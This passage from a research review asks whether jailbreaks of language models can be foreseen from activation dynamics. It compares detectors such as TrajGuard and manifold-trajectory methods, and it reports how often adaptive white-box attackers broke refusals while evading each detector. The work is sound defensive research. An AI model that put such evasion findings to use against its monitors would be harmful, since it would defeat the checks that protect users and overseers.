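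At $\alpha = \beta$, severity settles at one half. This point is a threshold only if harm is defined as beginning at one half. Under that definition, the first-passage time changes a lot around this point, because below it only noise can push severity past one half.

Carson tested the theory in simulations with chosen values for the constants, and did not fit it to text from a language model. The theory also assumes that a single severity score contains everything about the earlier text that matters for the next step. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their switching model to reasoning traces, but did not use it to measure whether recovery slows before a switch.

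### Attempts to measure slowing

There seems to be no published measurement of slower recovery before a jailbreak. The nearest test of critical slowing down in conversation comes from people. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, models two people who can either repair a misunderstanding or withdraw. If $q$ is the probability of repair, then

$$q_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha q_t - \kappa)}},$$

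where $\kappa$ is now the burden that misunderstanding places on the pair. This is the earlier feedback formula for refusing and complying sentences in different symbols. It has two stable states when $\beta\alpha$ exceeds 4, which corresponds to $gW$ exceeding 2.

Litchiowong analysed 652 conversations between Wikipedia editors, some of which broke down into personal attacks. Three measures of the language varied more before a breakdown than in conversations that stayed civil. The largest difference was 0.36 standard deviations. If the measure follows a bell curve in both groups, a conversation that breaks down would score higher than a civil one only about 60% of the time. The measure based most directly on the theory also used each speaker's words from the whole conversation, so it could not have been calculated in time to give a warning. Results from a second collection of 1,169 conversations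 were mixed.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports a test of how quickly groups of language models recover from a disturbance. The models exchanged messages until they all used the same label. The experimenters then made one model give a different label once and counted the extra rounds of disagreement that followed. In eight groups, the models' internal scores had still shown disagreement although their answers all matched. Five of these groups later lost their consensus without any forced change, compared with seven of the 73 groups without hidden disagreement, so hidden disagreement looks like a useful warning sign. But both kinds of group recovered almost immediately from the forced change, with 1.25 extra rounds of disagreement in groups with hidden disagreement and 1.08 in the others. With only eight groups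 showing hidden disagreement, the test could easily have missed a modest slowdown in recovery.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, looked for signs of approaching failure in AI agents that carry out long tasks by comparing what an agent seemed to believe about its situation with what was true. In a puzzle where they could add stress artificially, the amount of added stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In a customer service task, where stress arose on its own, early stress predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well. Experiments that deliberately drive a model towards failure may therefore make warning signs look much more reliable than they would be in practice.

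### Detectors that follow activations

Several jailbreak detectors do track how activations change, but they look for movement towards or away from known regions instead of slower recovery.

*TrajGuard* monitors an answer as the model generates it. It uses two regions of activation space, mapped beforehand from 8,000 harmless instructions and 10,000 malicious ones. At each new token, the system calculates how much further the activations are from the harmless region than from the malicious one, then averages this score over eight layers and the most recent tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive steps, the system pauses, and the model itself checks the request and the partial answer to determine whether to stop.

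Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, instead track a prompt's activations through the layers before the model writes anything. They keep a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, they rank all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, nearest first, and record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the new prompt is harmless, this average usually stays low throughout. Jailbreak prompts often look more malicious in the middle layers and more harmless in the later ones. A separate program learns the usual pattern for harmless prompts and flags departures from it, so the method needs no examples of jailbreaks.

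The two methods find drift in opposite directions, but on different time scales. A prompt's activations can move towards the harmless region from layer to layer, and the answer's activations can then move towards the malicious region from token to token.

Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, proposes a simpler signal that he calls semantic turbulence. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it measures how sharply the activation vector changes direction:

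$$v_l = 1 - \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}.$$

Turbulence is the variance of $v_l$ across the middle 80% of the layers in a single pass through the model. It is different from the rising variance of critical slowing down, which comes from repeated measurements of a state over time.

| | TrajGuard | Manifold trajectories | Semantic turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B | Four with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Two, with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters |
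| Detection | Average success of 12 attacks fell from 52–75% to 2–10% on the four smaller models | Average AUROC of 0.94 on 10 attacks; 95% of prompts from one attack caught on Llama 2 7B | No rate given |
| False alarms | None on ordinary requests; 1.5 points more on harmless requests that look harmful | 5% on ordinary requests; 2% on harmless requests with alarming words | No rate given |
| Time of alarm | Usually 18 to 33 tokens into the answer, 86 for the slowest attack | Before the first token | Before the first token |
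| Attackers who know the detector | Not tested | 76% caught on Llama 2, 85% on Vicuna | Not tested |

The drift signal is less precise than TrajGuard's overall results suggest. Removing the second check raised the false alarm rate by 18.4 points. Running only the second check, once every 40 tokens, gave the same false alarm rate as the full system but took about four times as long to detect attacks. Much of the benefit of following the trajectory may therefore be speed, though the comparison doesn't include how many attacks each version stopped.

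Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did the most to test attackers who know the detector. They gave the attacker full access to the model and searched for prompts that would break the model's refusal and look ordinary to the detector. Against four other detectors, the estimated share of attempts that did both averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. Against their own detector, it was 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. They calculated these figures by multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of prompts that escaped detection, which assumes that successful jailbreaks are no harder to detect than failed ones. The attacker also had to use an approximation because it couldn't optimise the ranks directly, so a better approximation might make the attack succeed more often.

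The evidence for semantic turbulence is much weaker. Rahman compared ten harmless prompts with ten adversarial ones. Turbulence was 75.4% higher for the adversarial prompts in Qwen2-1.5B, but 22.0% lower in Gemma-2B. He suggests that helping and refusing conflict in one model, while the other refuses by reflex. This explanation is a guess, because he tested only two models and the two sets of prompts also differed in style and subject. A developer would have to find out for each model whether high or low turbulence was the danger sign.

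*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracked how uncertain a model's intermediate layers were about the next token at each point in a prompt. Upward or downward trends in this uncertainty distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than its average level did. The signal was weaker at the final layer.

### Detection is easier than warning

A monitor can judge a finished answer, detect a failure under way or warn before one begins. TrajGuard mostly detects failures under way, since it responds to harmful content as it forms in the answer. The manifold method can block a jailbreak before any harmful text appears, but only after the attacker has finished the prompt. If the prompt moves the model into a complying state, the method detects the cause of the switch rather than predicting the switch.

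De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how much this distinction matters for a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to recognise a coming loop from 256 tokens before it began, and set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy answers would trigger a false alarm. For Apertus and Llama, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. For Mistral, it usually came after the loop had started.

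AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, did not show these differences. In Apertus, classifiers at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer's classifier flagged seven times as much of the text just before a loop as the worst layer's. A rule that checked only whether the answer had reached the maximum length also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never give a warning. Simple formulas based on repetition or the model's confidence gave warnings hardly more often than random alarms did. The warnings that were possible for two of the models came from classifiers trained on examples of this particular failure, not from a general sign of instability.

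A similar test for jailbreaks would need to identify where the switch begins, which resampling could do. In the distilled Llama model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, so a monitor would have almost no time to warn. It would have more time in GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome settled gradually.

Some evidence suggests that the outcome of a multi-turn attack can be predicted, though weakly, before the attack finishes. *PsychoPass* (2026) measured the path that a conversation takes as its wording changes from turn to turn. Using six turns, this predicted whether the attack would succeed with an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.70, and using only the first two or three turns worked about as well. Because later turns added little, the signal doesn't look like critical slowing down, which should become clearer as the switch approaches. The opening turns may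 instead reveal what kind of attack it is, and some kinds succeed more often than others.

A theory of how the switch happens can also be used to forecast it. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives a formula for how many acceptable outputs a model will produce before its first bad one. In this theory, the prompt and the earlier outputs compete for the model's attention, and the output tips when their combined effect favours the bad option. Tipping comes sooner if the earlier conversation resembles the bad option, and later if it points away from it. The paper reports that the formula agreed with observed tipping points in 18 combinations of model and prompt. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the comparison to models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The derivation simplifies the transformer heavily, for example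 by ignoring the order of the tokens and using one attention head per layer. A monitor would also need to know in advance what the bad option was, which is hard when users can ask for anything.

### How many alarms would be real?

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare jailbreaks are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Among 100,000 prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 other prompts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evaluated their method on equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. In a test like that, 95% of the same hypothetical detector's alarms would be real.

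Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real if the detector still caught 95 jailbreaks. It would usually catch fewer, because a stricter threshold misses more attacks. Boettiger and colleagues argue that the right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on how much harm each does. Many false alarms are acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, as in TrajGuard, but if it ends the conversation, a 5% false alarm rate would cut off thousands of ordinary users for every hundred jailbreaks.
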